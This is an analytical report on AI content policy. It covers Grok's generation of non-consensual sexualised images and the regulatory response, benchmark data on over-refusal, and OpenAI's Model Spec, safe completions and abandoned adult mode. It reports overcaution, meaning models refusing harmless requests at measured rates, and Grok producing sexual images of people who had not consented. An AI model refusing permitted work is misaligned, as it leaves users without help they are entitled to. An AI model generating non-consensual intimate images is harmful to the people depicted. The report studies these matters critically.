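Reuters found that Grok was still producing sexualised images of people, even when the user said that the person had not consented. The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) mentions this finding but does not date the tests. The tests are good evidence that Grok's limits failed in some cases, since a request that mentions the lack of consent should be among the easiest to catch, but they do not establish how Grok behaves in December 2026.

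### The investigations since January

Ofcom's investigation took nine months to reach the stage at which the regulator decides whether X broke the law. It has already led X to change its systems, after Ofcom found that some users who had not verified their age could see pornography on the site. In October Ofcom said it would concentrate on how X handles illegal content and complaints. A month earlier, it had told the wider industry that companies had only weeks left to adopt measures against illegal intimate images and deepfakes (Ofcom, 2026).

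The European Commission is investigating whether X properly assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok's functions to its network (European Commission, *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026). The investigation had produced no outcome by 3 December, when Vergnolle described it as a test of the whole Digital Services Act. Vergnolle sees little chance that the Commission will enforce its rules on disinformation or addictive design if it cannot enforce them on child abuse images, which are the most clearly illegal. Meanwhile, the United States government has pressed Europe to enforce the law less strictly.

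California does not appear to have announced a result. There are also private lawsuits. Vergnolle cites accusations that the company trained Grok on child sexual abuse material, and a complaint that it failed to use "industry-standard guardrails". A court could order damages if the claimants prove these allegations, but that would be long after the images appeared.

### Which pressure moved the company

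X and xAI made both January concessions before any of these investigations had reached a finding, so they were responding either to consequences they expected or to the two national blocks.

A week of complaints and press coverage led only to a warning. The first limit on the tool came a day after the Commission's order to keep documents, while Britain's prime minister was openly considering a ban. The broader restrictions followed five days later, after two countries had blocked Grok and two more authorities had opened investigations. This sequence suggests that the threat of legal action and of being blocked mattered more than criticism. The second limit of 14 January also suggests this, because it left the feature on wherever it was legal, which a company moved mainly by moral disapproval would have had little reason to do.

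The ban on editing is harder to explain by legal risk alone, because it also applied where such edits were lawful. X may have found one worldwide limit easier to build, or its managers may have decided they could not defend the edits anywhere.

California's investigation probably didn't cause the restrictions, though it may have affected their timing. The company announced them within hours and had almost certainly been preparing them already. Pressure from Indonesia and Malaysia is a more likely cause. Both countries had already cut off access to Grok, but only until it had effective safeguards, so the company could hope to restore access by changing the product. Ofcom's potential fine was far larger, but the company knew it would take months at least.

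Because the causes all grew in the same fortnight, these dates still cannot show which of them led to the restrictions. Politicians acted partly because journalists and researchers had given them evidence, so criticism may have mattered a great deal even if it did not influence the company directly. The documents that the Commission ordered X to preserve may show when staff began work on each restriction and what reasons they gave. The order lasted until the end of 2026, according to Creatives Unite's *The Commission Opens Official Probe Into X Over AI Chatbot's Role*.

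Public anger may even have benefited X. Vergnolle cites a *Le Monde* report that French prosecutors suspected Musk of encouraging the controversy to inflate the company's value. If the prosecutors are right, bad publicity alone did not deter X, and critics could succeed only by persuading someone else to penalize it in another way.

### An old norm and a new duty for developers

The norm against sexual images of people who have not consented is much older than Grok. xAI's policy prohibited sexualising children before the scandal, and X acknowledged in a warning to users that some of the images could be illegal. Musk accused critics of wanting censorship, which questions their motives but does not defend undressing a stranger. Finnemore and Sikkink treat such justifications as a sign that those who resist a norm still recognise it.

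People already expected developers to act as well. In January 2024, sexual AI images of the singer Taylor Swift spread on X, where one post reportedly had over 47 million views before its removal. Microsoft then changed its image generator to prevent similar abuse. Google's policy had also explicitly prohibited non-consensual intimate images since December 2024, so xAI was departing from a practice its larger rivals had already adopted.

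The newer idea is that a company must prevent the images before anyone asks for them. The older norm applied mainly to the people who made or shared a picture, and X appealed to it when it threatened to punish its users. X's critics wanted the same rule to apply to the company that supplied the tool. In Bicchieri's terms, the rule was spreading from one population, users, to another, developers. Michael McNamara, one of the European Parliament's two lead negotiators on the ban that followed, described the newer approach as "stopping it at source" (quoted in Kitson, 2026, *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*).

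The norm looked weaker among X's users, thousands of whom asked for the images in public. Some may never have accepted the norm, while others may have joined in because everyone else seemed to be doing it, as Bicchieri's account predicts.

The norm against undressing images concerns consent rather than sexual content. People disagree far more about erotica with fictional characters, so OpenAI's plan to allow erotica for adults caused a different kind of dispute.

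### American law on intimate images

In the United States, the Take It Down Act of 2025 made it a crime to publish intimate images of people, including AI deepfakes, without their consent. Since May 2026, it has also required platforms to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request. The Act does not make it a crime to generate such an image and keep it private, and it does not require developers to build safeguards into their models.

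A developer's own liability is less clear. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 protects online services from liability for content that their users create. When Grok generates the picture and posts it from its own account, it is hard to call the user the only creator. Riana Pfefferkorn, a researcher at Stanford University, told Nolan that this was the first time a platform had itself generated non-consensual pornography at scale. She thought the laws on child sexual abuse material posed the greatest legal risk to the company. Texas has explicitly extended its law on such material to AI-generated images. A federal bill, the No Fakes Act, would give Americans a right to control the use of their voice and likeness.

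### The European ban

In the same week as X's second set of restrictions, members of the European Parliament called for a ban on "nudification" tools, which undress people in photographs. Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, at first thought the Digital Services Act and other existing laws were enough, according to Agence Europe's *Explicit ban on AI models that generate sexual deepfakes*. But Tech Policy Press' *EU Moves to Regulate AI Nudification But Key Challenges Remain* points out that the Act, which governs platforms and search engines, covers Grok inside X but misses many stand-alone undressing apps.

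Parliament and the member states reached a provisional deal in early May, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on ‘nudification’ apps* (2026). The ban has applied since 2 December 2026. The process took less than eleven months, which is quick for a European law. Legislators saved time by adding the ban to the Digital Omnibus, a bill to simplify the EU's AI Act. McNamara told Euronews (2026) that they saw the bill as a chance to close a gap in the law.

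The ban covers AI systems that make realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person in sexually explicit activities, without the person's explicit consent. It also covers systems that make child sexual abuse material. Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, quotes the conditions under which a provider breaks the law:

1. Making such material is the system's intended purpose; or
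2. Such material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" that requires no significant technical modification, and the system lacks reasonable safeguards to reliably prevent it and to correct misuse that people report.

A dedicated undressing app meets the first condition. The second is meant for general tools such as Grok, whose developers cannot escape the ban just by saying they built the tool for something else. Someone who uses an AI system breaks the law only if they use it to make the prohibited material. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for smaller companies.

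National authorities and the Commission's AI Office enforce the ban, and individuals can complain to them or go directly to court, according to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification’ apps starts to apply*. On the ban's first day, the Commission also asked Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta how they were keeping such apps from spreading. These companies can stop an app from reaching new users much faster than an authority can fine an operator who may be anonymous or live abroad.

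That afternoon, nine of the ten most popular nudification sites were still available in the EU, according to research commissioned by Green members of the European Parliament and reported in NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026). The tenth, which operated under Estonian law, appeared to have closed. The ten sites had more than 38 million visits in October, including over six million from the EU. One day is too short to judge enforcement, but the figures give researchers a baseline. If visits from the EU have not fallen by mid-2027, Vergnolle's doubt about passing new rules before enforcing old ones will look justified.

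### Lawful images that a ban might catch

There is a serious argument that broad bans suppress lawful images, though Musk's charge of censorship was a poor answer to pictures of undressed children. An AI system cannot detect whether the person pictured has consented. A swimwear shop with a model's written permission, a woman editing her own holiday photograph and a man undressing a colleague may all send much the same request. A company that could be fined 7% of its turnover for failing to block the third will probably block all of them, and it may remove nudity from its tools altogether, including in art and medical teaching. Critics of broad bans would rather punish the person who publishes an abusive image, as the American Act does, than restrict the tool.

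Supporters of the ban can reply that punishment after publication comes too late. By then the victim has been harmed, the offender may be anonymous, and other people may have copied the image many times. Supporters can also point out that the European text is narrow. It does not cover cartoons, written erotica or nude images of invented people, provided that no real person is identifiable. It also exempts edits that do not increase the exposure of intimate parts. Providers of general tools need reasonable and adequate safeguards, so one mistake does not automatically make a system illegal.

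This reply answers most of the objection, but a realistic nude satire of a head of state could still fall under the ban, because the provisions that Jarovsky quotes contain no exception for satire about adults. A company may also block more than the law requires because it cannot easily check consent. The loss to satirists, who can still draw cartoons, seems small next to the injury to a woman in a fake photograph, which she has no comparable way to undo.

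The ban is also narrower than X's own restrictions. X blocked edits that put real people in bikinis, which would stop the swimwear shop. The European text refers to intimate parts and sexually explicit activities, so it probably doesn't cover an ordinary bikini image, even though "put her in a bikini" was a typical request during the scandal. It is less clear whether the ban covers images of people in transparent clothing. The Commission has published draft guidelines on how the ban applies and is taking comments until 8 January 2027.

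## Pressure for fewer limits: over-refusal and charges of censorship

Many users of AI models complain that limits meant to stop harm also block harmless requests, such as a swimwear shop's request to edit its own photographs. Critics who want fewer limits make at least four different arguments, though they often group them all under the word "censorship".

| Complaint | Premises | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
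| Over-refusal | Models refuse many harmless requests. Each such refusal costs the user something and protects nobody. | Developers should refuse fewer requests. |
| Paternalism | Adults may decide for themselves what lawful material to read and make. A company that sells a tool has no authority over that decision. | Developers should refuse only what the law forbids. |
| Political bias | Many people rely on models for information and writing. Models treat one political side's requests better than the other's. | Developers should make their models neutral. |
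| Lost credibility | Developers describe trivial restrictions as "safety". People who notice stop trusting anyone who uses the word, including researchers who work on catastrophic risks. | Developers should restrict less visibly, or stop calling such restrictions safety. |

A developer can address one of these complaints and make another worse. If it evened out refusals between political parties by refusing more of one party's requests, it would address the charge of political bias but increase over-refusal. A more accurate classifier would reduce over-refusal but would not address the objection that a company is deciding what adults may write.

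Few people would defend refusing a harmless request, but loosening a filter usually lets more harmful requests through as well. People who argue for looser filters therefore need evidence about how many more harmful answers come with each reduction in mistaken refusals.

Developers accused of paternalism can reply that requests affect people other than the user, and that declining to write something does not stop anyone else from writing it. Newspapers, for example, turn down lawful letters. This reply is weaker when a few companies supply the tools most people use, because the same refusal from all of them works much like a ban.

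The main problem with the argument about political bias is that neutrality is hard to define. For example, if one party's supporters repeat more false claims about vaccines, a truthful model will correct that party's supporters more often. A model that corrected both groups equally often would be neutral in one sense but less accurate.

Since at least 2022, some people concerned about catastrophic risks have argued that refusing minor requests in the name of "safety" makes the public less likely to trust warnings about those risks. They add that a filter hides a dangerous ability without removing it, so the model may look safer than it is. They have offered little evidence for the loss of trust beyond irritated posts on social media, and it seems doubtful that many people's views on engineered epidemics depend on whether an image generator will draw a nude. Researchers could test for this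 loss of trust by showing people the same refusal, labelled either "safety" or "legal reasons", and then asking how much they trust research on catastrophic risks.

As one remedy, supporters of this argument propose removing material from the training data, which users may resent less than an open refusal. But outsiders can rarely see that kind of limit, so they can't contest it. They can see and contest a restriction if the developer admits that it exists to avoid lawsuits.

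### How often models refuse harmless requests

*OR-Bench* (Cui, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) measures over-refusal with 80,000 harmless prompts that look dangerous. Ordinary prompts rarely draw a refusal, so the researchers first had Mixtral, an open-weight model with few restrictions, write 2,000 harmful prompts in each of ten categories, such as violence, privacy and self-harm. Mixtral then turned each of these into five prompts that only sound harmful. For example, a request about killing someone might become a question about how to make a realistic prop knife for a play.

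Three other models then voted on whether each rewritten prompt was safe. When checked against expert judgements, this panel passed 16% of the harmful prompts and 96% of the safe ones. At those rates, if 100 of 1,000 rewritten prompts were still harmful, the panel would pass 16 harmful prompts and 864 safe ones, so about 1.8% of the prompts that passed would be harmful.

The researchers also made two smaller sets. One contains about 1,000 hard prompts that the panel judged safe but at least three of the largest or newest models refused. The other contains 600 harmful prompts, so that a model cannot do well by answering everything.

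Cui and colleagues tested 32 models and ranked them by how often they refused harmful prompts and by how often they refused hard harmless ones. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.89, where 1 would mean that they matched exactly. The researchers conclude that in most models, greater safety comes with more over-refusal.

A correlation across models from different companies cannot show that on its own, but another of their experiments provides stronger evidence. They instructed four models to be both helpful and safe. GPT-3.5 Turbo then refused around 35% more harmful prompts and 55% more harmless ones, while Mistral Large refused around 20% more harmful prompts and only 10% more harmless ones. Greater caution therefore made both models refuse more harmless prompts, but the increase was much smaller for Mistral Large.

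The researchers' results on the hard prompts show how much refusal rates changed between versions:

| Developer | Earlier model | Refused | Later model | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-3.5 Turbo (March 2023) | 57.4% | GPT-3.5 Turbo (January 2024) | 12.7% |
| Anthropic | Claude 3 Opus | 91.0% | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 43.8% |
| Meta | Llama 2 70B | 96.0% | Llama 3.1 70B | 3.0% |
| Google | Gemini 1.0 Pro | 9.7% | Gemini 1.5 Pro | 88.0% |

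These percentages overstate how often users would be refused, because the researchers selected prompts that models had already refused. OpenAI's improvement also came partly from a looser threshold, since the January 2024 version refused only 62% of the harmful prompts. Google's later models, by contrast, refused far more harmful prompts and also more harmless ones. Gemini 1.5 Pro was itself on the three-judge panel that had rated the hard prompts safe.

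More recent models do better on the same test. In August 2026, *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (Jordan, 2026) tested six models on several public sets of prompts. Three of the sets below contain harmless prompts, and HarmBench contains harmful ones. The figures are the percentages of prompts refused.

| Model | XSTest | OR-Bench hard set | FalseReject | HarmBench |
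|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, including filter blocks | 1.6 | 23.6 | 28.7 | 94.3 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.6 | 32.8 | 45.2 | 98.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.8 | 9.9 | 26.3 | 71.2 |
| GPT-5 mini | 2.8 | 25.9 | 36.7 | 94.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.4 | 19.3 | 27.1 | 91.6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.4 | 7.0 | 15.2 | 82.2 |

These models now score about the same on XSTest, an older set of 250 handwritten questions such as one about Harry Potter's criminal history, but their scores still differ on the newer FalseReject. Part of the improvement on OR-Bench may be superficial, because its prompts have been public since 2024 and developers could have trained on them.

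The trade-off persists. The six models' refusal rankings on the OR-Bench hard set and HarmBench again have a correlation of 0.89. Six models are a small sample, though, and the table leaves out a modest number of filter blocks for GPT-5.6 Sol and the Gemini models.

A separate classifier caused about 74% of Opus 5's refusals on the OR-Bench hard set, so retraining the model to refuse less would leave most of them in place.

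Over-refusal is much worse in some specialised fields. *RefusalBench* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.7 refused 12 harmless prompts about biological research in 92% of attempts. Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek R1 refused less than 1% of the full set, but that set included riskier prompts, so a low refusal rate is not necessarily good. Models also refuse tasks in tests unrelated to safety. In *GlobeBench* (2026), which measures how well models simulate environments in text, Claude Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 each refused about 41% of the items, down from 80% for Fable 5, whose filters had drawn many complaints. Sixteen of the 20 models tested had no such refusals.

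### Google's images of people

In February 2024 Google suspended its Gemini chatbot's image tool about three weeks after launching it, because of complaints about both political bias and over-refusal. The tool had been producing pictures that inaccurately showed people of colour in historical scenes. Critics including Elon Musk called the company "woke" (Morris, 2024, *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch as complaints surge*, 22 February).

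Google apologised the next day. In *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, senior vice-president Raghavan (2024) admitted that some images were "inaccurate or even offensive". Engadget's *Google explains why Gemini's image generation feature overcorrected for diversity* quotes the two causes he gave. Google had tuned the tool to show a wide range of people, but the tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range". The model had also become "way more cautious" than Google intended and refused prompts that were not offensive.

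The first error was to vary ethnicity even when the request implied it, as with an eighteenth-century pope. Varying it makes sense for a picture of a nurse, because that request leaves ethnicity open. Google's account describes a technical failure, while its critics saw the company's politics in it. They may both be right, because somebody at Google chose diversity as a goal and nobody checked thoroughly enough how it would affect historical scenes. Haste probably contributed too. Allyn (2024) described how the success of ChatGPT had pushed the large technology companies to rush out products that they had studied privately for years.

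Google's immediate response was to stop generating all images of people, so complaints about hidden adjustments temporarily led to a tighter limit. Critics who want fewer limits often run this risk, since withdrawing a feature is the fastest way for a company to end a scandal about it.

### OpenAI's "intellectual freedom" and looser image rules

A year later, without any comparable scandal, OpenAI loosened the Model Spec, its written rules for how its models should behave. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) explained that the 12 February revision embraced "intellectual freedom" and that "no idea is inherently off limits for discussion", as long as the model does not cause significant harm. Under the revised rules, the model should give thoughtful answers on politically or culturally sensitive subjects without promoting an agenda, but it should still never give detailed instructions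 for building a bomb or violating someone's privacy.

One section of the document was meant to list every reason for which OpenAI wants its models to refuse requests. If the list is complete, a model needs a listed reason to refuse and shouldn't do so just because a subject seems delicate. But the list leaves plenty of room for judgement, because someone has to decide what counts as significant harm.

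OpenAI reported that its models followed the Model Spec better than they had in May 2024, and attributed most of the gain to better training rather than to the new rules. It also ran pilot studies in which about 1,000 people reviewed the rules and the models' behaviour. OpenAI acknowledged that these studies did not yet reflect broad perspectives, though they influenced some of the changes. The studies are not enough to show that OpenAI was following a shift in public opinion. Support for offensive content was low in Mchangama's survey, so OpenAI's position may even have been more permissive than the public's.

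In March 2025 OpenAI added image generation to GPT-4o and relaxed its rules on what users could create. Joanne Jang, who led its work on model behaviour, published the reasons. Willison (2025), in *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities*, quotes her as saying that OpenAI was moving from "blanket refusals in sensitive areas" to a more precise approach aimed at real-world harm. She also wrote that employees of AI companies "should not be the arbiters" of what people may create.

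In that sentence, Jang accepts most of the argument about paternalism, but OpenAI's policy did not go as far. Its employees still decided which images cause real-world harm, and still refused lawful images they considered harmful. A company that operates a model has to set some limits, so Jang's principle is more useful as a reason for restraint than as a rule about who decides.

In longer extracts, which the blogger lennxa reposted under the same title, Jang wrote that broad restrictions feel safest and that people rarely consider the ideas and inventions that never appear because a company feared the worst. For example, if a teaching tool is never built, no one can complain about it.

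The argument is sound, but some harms also go unseen, and a developer cannot weigh the two by considering only the benefits. It could get at least some evidence about both by applying the looser rules to some users first and comparing what they make with what other users make.

Willison welcomed the change for a different reason. When only OpenAI had models worth using, its limits seemed to impose San Francisco's values on the whole world. By 2025 many organisations in other countries were producing good models, so a user who disliked one company's judgement could more easily switch to another company's model.

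### The order against "woke AI"

On 23 July 2025, the Trump administration issued an executive order that made freedom from political bias a condition of selling AI to the United States government. *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025) describes diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) as one of the most destructive ideologies that can distort a model's output. Its examples include a model that refused to make images celebrating white people's achievements but made them for people of other races (Federal Register, 2025).

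The order requires federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. The first, "truth-seeking", requires models to answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty. The second, "ideological neutrality", bars developers from intentionally building partisan or ideological judgements into outputs, unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. The order also says the government should hesitate to regulate models on the private market, so developers that don't sell to agencies can ignore it.

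Agencies learned how to apply the principles from a memo by the director of the White House budget office, Vought (2025), *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*. Vendors must provide at least:

- their acceptable use policy;
- a summary of the model, its training or its data;
- guidance for users;
- a way for users to report outputs that break the principles.

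An agency can ask for more information, such as the vendor's instructions to the model, the types of output its filters restrict, and any changes the vendor made to comply with another government's rules. The agency can end the contract if the vendor refuses to correct a violation. Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their procedures, and the memo expires after two years unless the budget office extends it.

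The memo relies more on paperwork than on testing models. Hickok (2026), whose organisation campaigns on AI policy, objected in *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps* that vendors evaluate themselves and that agencies have to amend existing contracts only "to the extent practicable". Hickok added that agencies kept using Grok, although it had produced claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa and cast doubt on the Holocaust death toll. As of March 2026, Hickok wrote, the administration had not imposed the harsh consequences that one of its officials had promised for models that fail to seek the truth. If that is still true, nobody has been punished under the order, and the continued use of Grok suggests that officials care more about some kinds of bias than others.

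The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts that many agencies use, has since softened the wording in its own draft clause for AI purchases. Palantir, Microsoft, Nvidia and other companies objected to parts of the clause, including its "unbiased AI principles", according to *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, August 2026).

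The final clause took effect on 19 October. It mostly drops that phrase and no longer bans embedding "partisan or ideological judgments", according to *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026). The contractor must make "reasonable efforts" to build a model that answers factual questions accurately, but the government may still test the model for "unsolicited ideological content" and suspend its use at any time. The contractor must also report within seven days any material change that significantly increases bias or weakens safety guardrails, so the clause also discourages some kinds of loosening.

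The law firm Wiley notes in *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* that the clause, where it applies, overrides any conflicting policy of the contractor. That would include a developer's usage policy.

The Pentagon kept the original language. In a memo of 20 October, it gave buyers templates for writing the unbiased AI principles into solicitations and contracts and told them that compliance is mandatory (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*). Two federal buyers thus adopted noticeably different wording within two days. A company that wants to sell the same model to both has a reason to meet the stricter terms, and it may prefer not to maintain a separate version for the public. Comparing the government and public versions of a model would show whether the order affects ordinary users, but outsiders usually cannot get access to the government versions.

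### Safe completions

In August 2025 OpenAI described a training method that tries to reduce both over-refusal and harmful answers. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) explain in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* that earlier models learned to decide from the request whether to comply or refuse, which made them sensitive to wording. OpenAI's o3 model gave full details when a user asked in neutral, technical language how to wire a circuit that sets off fireworks from a distance, but refused when the user asked for the same details more bluntly.

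GPT-5 learned to judge its own answer instead. OpenAI first trained it on examples of three kinds of response: a full answer to a harmless request, a general answer without operational detail where the subject is restricted, and a refusal that explains itself and suggests alternatives. Reinforcement learning then rewarded each response by multiplying two scores between 0 and 1:

*reward = helpfulness × safety*

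Suppose someone asks how thieves break into cars. A detailed method might score 0.9 for helpfulness but only 0.1 for safety, for a reward of 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. A bare refusal is completely safe but almost useless, so its reward might be 0.1 × 1 = 0.1. An overview of common methods, with advice on protecting a car, might get 0.7 × 1 = 0.7, so the model learns to give that kind of answer.

OpenAI rewrote its policy on illegal activity. The model had been supposed to refuse when a user appeared to be asking for instructions in wrongdoing, but it is now supposed to consider whether an answer would make wrongdoing materially easier. If the user states an intention to hurt someone, the model should still refuse, even if the information would otherwise be allowed.

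Yuan and colleagues compared GPT-5 with o3 on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users. GPT-5's answers were more helpful and complied with OpenAI's policy more often, by 9 percentage points on requests with unclear intent and 10 points on malicious ones. Because GPT-5 differs from o3 in many other ways, the researchers also trained two smaller models that were meant to differ only in training method. The gains between these models were smaller. The new method improved safety on requests with unclear intent and left it about the same on others, though it did slightly worse on malicious requests about illegal activity.

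Unsafe answers also became less harmful. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, a grading model rated 42.7% of o3's unsafe answers as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 14.7% of GPT-5's.

Human reviewers who did not see OpenAI's policy reached similar conclusions when they compared answers to 2,000 prompts about illegal behaviour. They rated 90% of GPT-5's answers safe, compared with 85% of o3's, and found GPT-5 more helpful in 56% of comparisons and o3 in 32%. For the two smaller models, they rated 90% and 87% of answers safe, and found each model more helpful in 53% and 30% of comparisons, respectively. This is the best evidence that the method itself works, because the comparison isolates the training and the reviewers used their own judgement. However, OpenAI ran the study.

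The helpfulness scores on malicious requests are less impressive than they look. The method raised them by more than 1 point in the smaller models, on a scale from 1 to 4. But a bare refusal scores 1 and a refusal with concrete alternatives can score 3, so a model can score higher without seeming more helpful to someone who wants a bomb recipe.

Safe completions also tighten some limits. GPT-5 declined to give figures for the fireworks circuit, even when the request used the neutral wording that o3 had answered. It referred the user to professional standards and the manufacturer's data instead. A licensed technician who needed the figures quickly would have preferred o3's answer. AI Watchman counts only refusals, so its finding that GPT-5 refuses less often does not show that GPT-5 is more helpful.

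The method has also not ended refusals of harmless requests, as GPT-5.6 Sol's 26% on FalseReject shows. Cui and colleagues had already called refusal "a false binary" in 2024 and asked for finer distinctions. Later research such as *ALTSTEER* (2026) keeps the refusal but tries to add an explanation and a constructive alternative. That would make refusals less irritating but would not satisfy anyone who thinks the company should not refuse at all.

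### Political accommodation or long-held belief

OpenAI's changes in early 2025 have two competing explanations. One is that the company was accommodating a new president whose supporters accused technology firms of censorship. The other is that it had long believed models should refuse less and was now acting on that belief.

The timing supports the view that OpenAI was accommodating the new administration. It published its commitment to intellectual freedom 23 days after Donald Trump's inauguration, in language that the administration's supporters were likely to welcome. The company also stood to gain from good relations with the government, and Hickok mentions a later contract that gave federal agencies its services for $1. The order against "woke AI" cannot have caused the changes, since it came five months after the revised Model Spec, but OpenAI could have anticipated something like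 it.

The earlier record suggests that developers sincerely wanted fewer refusals. OpenAI cut GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals of hard harmless prompts from 57% to 13% between March 2023 and January 2024, before the result of the 2024 US election was known. It published the first Model Spec in May 2024, and Meta's models had loosened even more by the middle of that year. But this record mostly concerns requests that merely sound dangerous, such as a question about a prop knife. A company can sincerely dislike refusing those and still have changed its treatment of political subjects to please a government.

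Competition could explain the same facts even if politics and principle played no part. Users who get too many refusals can switch to another model, and by 2025 they had more models to choose from.

Several kinds of evidence would help separate these explanations. The most direct would be drafts of the revised Model Spec from before November 2024 that already contained the passages on intellectual freedom. Researchers could also check where the models became less restrictive. If OpenAI acted on a general belief, its models should have become more willing to discuss sex education and drug use as well as gender and race, and to mock politicians of both parties. If they loosened only on the subjects that conservatives complained about, that would suggest accommodation. If Mistral AI in France loosened its models just as much in the same months, competition would be the more likely cause, because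 Mistral had less reason to please the US government.

Refusals fell before 2025, so for now it seems likely that OpenAI would have loosened its rules under any president, though politics may have influenced the timing and how it described the change. If the administration objected to a type of lawful output, such as satire of the president, and OpenAI kept allowing it at the risk of losing federal contracts, that would be strong evidence that the company believes in intellectual freedom. If OpenAI instead restricted such satire, or tightened its rules again soon after a president with different views took office, political accommodation would be the better explanation.

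## Different rules for adults and teenagers: OpenAI's adult mode

Critics who want tighter limits and critics who want looser ones usually argue about a single rule for everyone. If parents want ChatGPT to refuse to write erotic stories because their children use it, and other adults want it to write them, any single rule will disappoint one side. A developer can try to satisfy both by setting separate rules for adults and minors.

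Cinemas have long restricted films by age, and few people find it inconsistent that a film suits a 30-year-old but not a ten-year-old. Bicchieri defines a norm as belonging to a particular population, so a strict rule for teenagers can exist alongside a looser one for adults. Developers also restrict access by profession, for example by offering hacking tools only to security specialists.

Setting different rules by age works only if the developer can reliably tell adults from minors. Otherwise it will apply the adult rules to some minors and restrict some adults as if they were minors. The content must also be acceptable for adults, because an age check doesn't resolve objections that apply to users of any age. Even a perfect age check would not have made Grok's undressing images acceptable, because the women in the photographs had not consented.

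Cinemas meet both conditions fairly easily. A cashier can look at the customer, and a classification board watches the finished film before anyone buys a ticket. A chatbot developer cannot see the user and does not know in advance what the model will write.

### From announcement to indefinite delay

In August 2025 Sam Altman told a podcaster that OpenAI had resisted short-term ways to increase growth, such as adding a "sex bot avatar" to ChatGPT. In October Altman announced plans to allow erotica for adults in ChatGPT starting in December. *Sam Altman says OpenAI isn’t the ‘moral police of the world’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) described the criticism that followed. The investor Mark Cuban doubted that OpenAI could keep children out and worried that chatbots might be addictive for young adults. The National Center on Sexual Exploitation, a campaign group, also objected.

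Altman replied that OpenAI was "not the elected moral police of the world" and compared the plan to age limits on R-rated films. He argued that adults should have a lot of freedom to use AI as they want, though OpenAI would still forbid content that harms others and would respond appropriately to users in a mental-health crisis. OpenAI would therefore have to assess users' mental state as well as their age, which is harder because an identity card can't verify it.

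OpenAI never launched the feature. The table separates the reasons OpenAI gave from those that newspapers attributed to people inside or close to the company.

| Date | What happened | OpenAI's stated reason | Reported reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Altman announces erotica for adults | Adults' freedom | Growth and revenue |
| December 2025 | The planned launch date passes; the new target is early 2026 | | |
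| Early March 2026 | OpenAI delays the feature again, without a new date | Other updates had higher priority | Advisers' objections; errors in age prediction |
| Late March 2026 | OpenAI shelves the feature indefinitely | Long-term research must come first | Objections from staff, advisers and investors; technical problems |

When OpenAI delayed adult mode a second time, a spokesperson said the company still believed in "treating adults like adults" but that getting the experience right would take more time, according to TechRadar's *ChatGPT has delayed the roll out of its adult mode again*. Three weeks later, OpenAI told the *Financial Times* that it wanted to study the effects of sexually explicit chats and emotional attachments before making any decision about the product. *OpenAI shelves plans for erotic chatbot* (2026) reports that the company had "nothing further to add" when the news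 agency AFP asked for comment.

The reported reasons are more detailed. According to a *Wall Street Journal* investigation summarised in The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*, OpenAI's council of eight outside wellbeing experts unanimously opposed the plan in January. They argued that erotic chats could make users emotionally dependent on ChatGPT and that minors would get round the age check. One member, thinking of users who had died by suicide after growing attached to the chatbot, warned of a "sexy suicide coach". OpenAI employees worried that users might use the mode compulsively, drift towards more extreme material and neglect real relationships.

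The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026), citing the *Financial Times*, reports that some employees could not see how the feature fitted OpenAI's mission of benefiting humanity, and some investors asked why the company would risk its reputation for a "relatively small upside". It adds that engineers struggled to build the feature. OpenAI had trained its models to avoid sexual content, and when engineers trained them on data that included it, the models also produced scenes of incest and bestiality that were hard to filter out.

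Futurism cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that OpenAI fired the vice president in charge of product policy, who had told colleagues that she opposed the plan for adult mode. OpenAI said it dismissed her for discriminating against a male employee and that her departure was unrelated to any issue she had raised. She called the discrimination allegation "absolutely false". The timing alone isn't enough to tell which account is right.

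If these reports are accurate, the plan met neither condition for setting different rules for adults and teenagers. The age check let too many minors through, and the advisers thought the feature could hurt adults as well.

It is harder to say which objection stopped adult mode. The advisers' vote in January did not, because OpenAI told them it would go ahead anyway. Investors may have had more influence. OpenAI closed Sora, its video app, the same week it shelved the feature, and it had just listed lawsuits over users' deaths among the main risks to its business. It was cutting side projects and had little reason to keep one that annoyed its investors. But OpenAI's stated reason is also plausible, since it concerns the same emotional attachments that worried the advisers. That explanation would be much more convincing if OpenAI published studies of those attachments.

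Unlike xAI in January, OpenAI gave up its plan before the public could use the product, and no regulator had ordered it to. It did so even though smaller companies already sold erotic chatbots and it could have argued that its own would add little. Those companies' products did not put OpenAI's reputation at risk, and they were not already on the phones of millions of teenagers.

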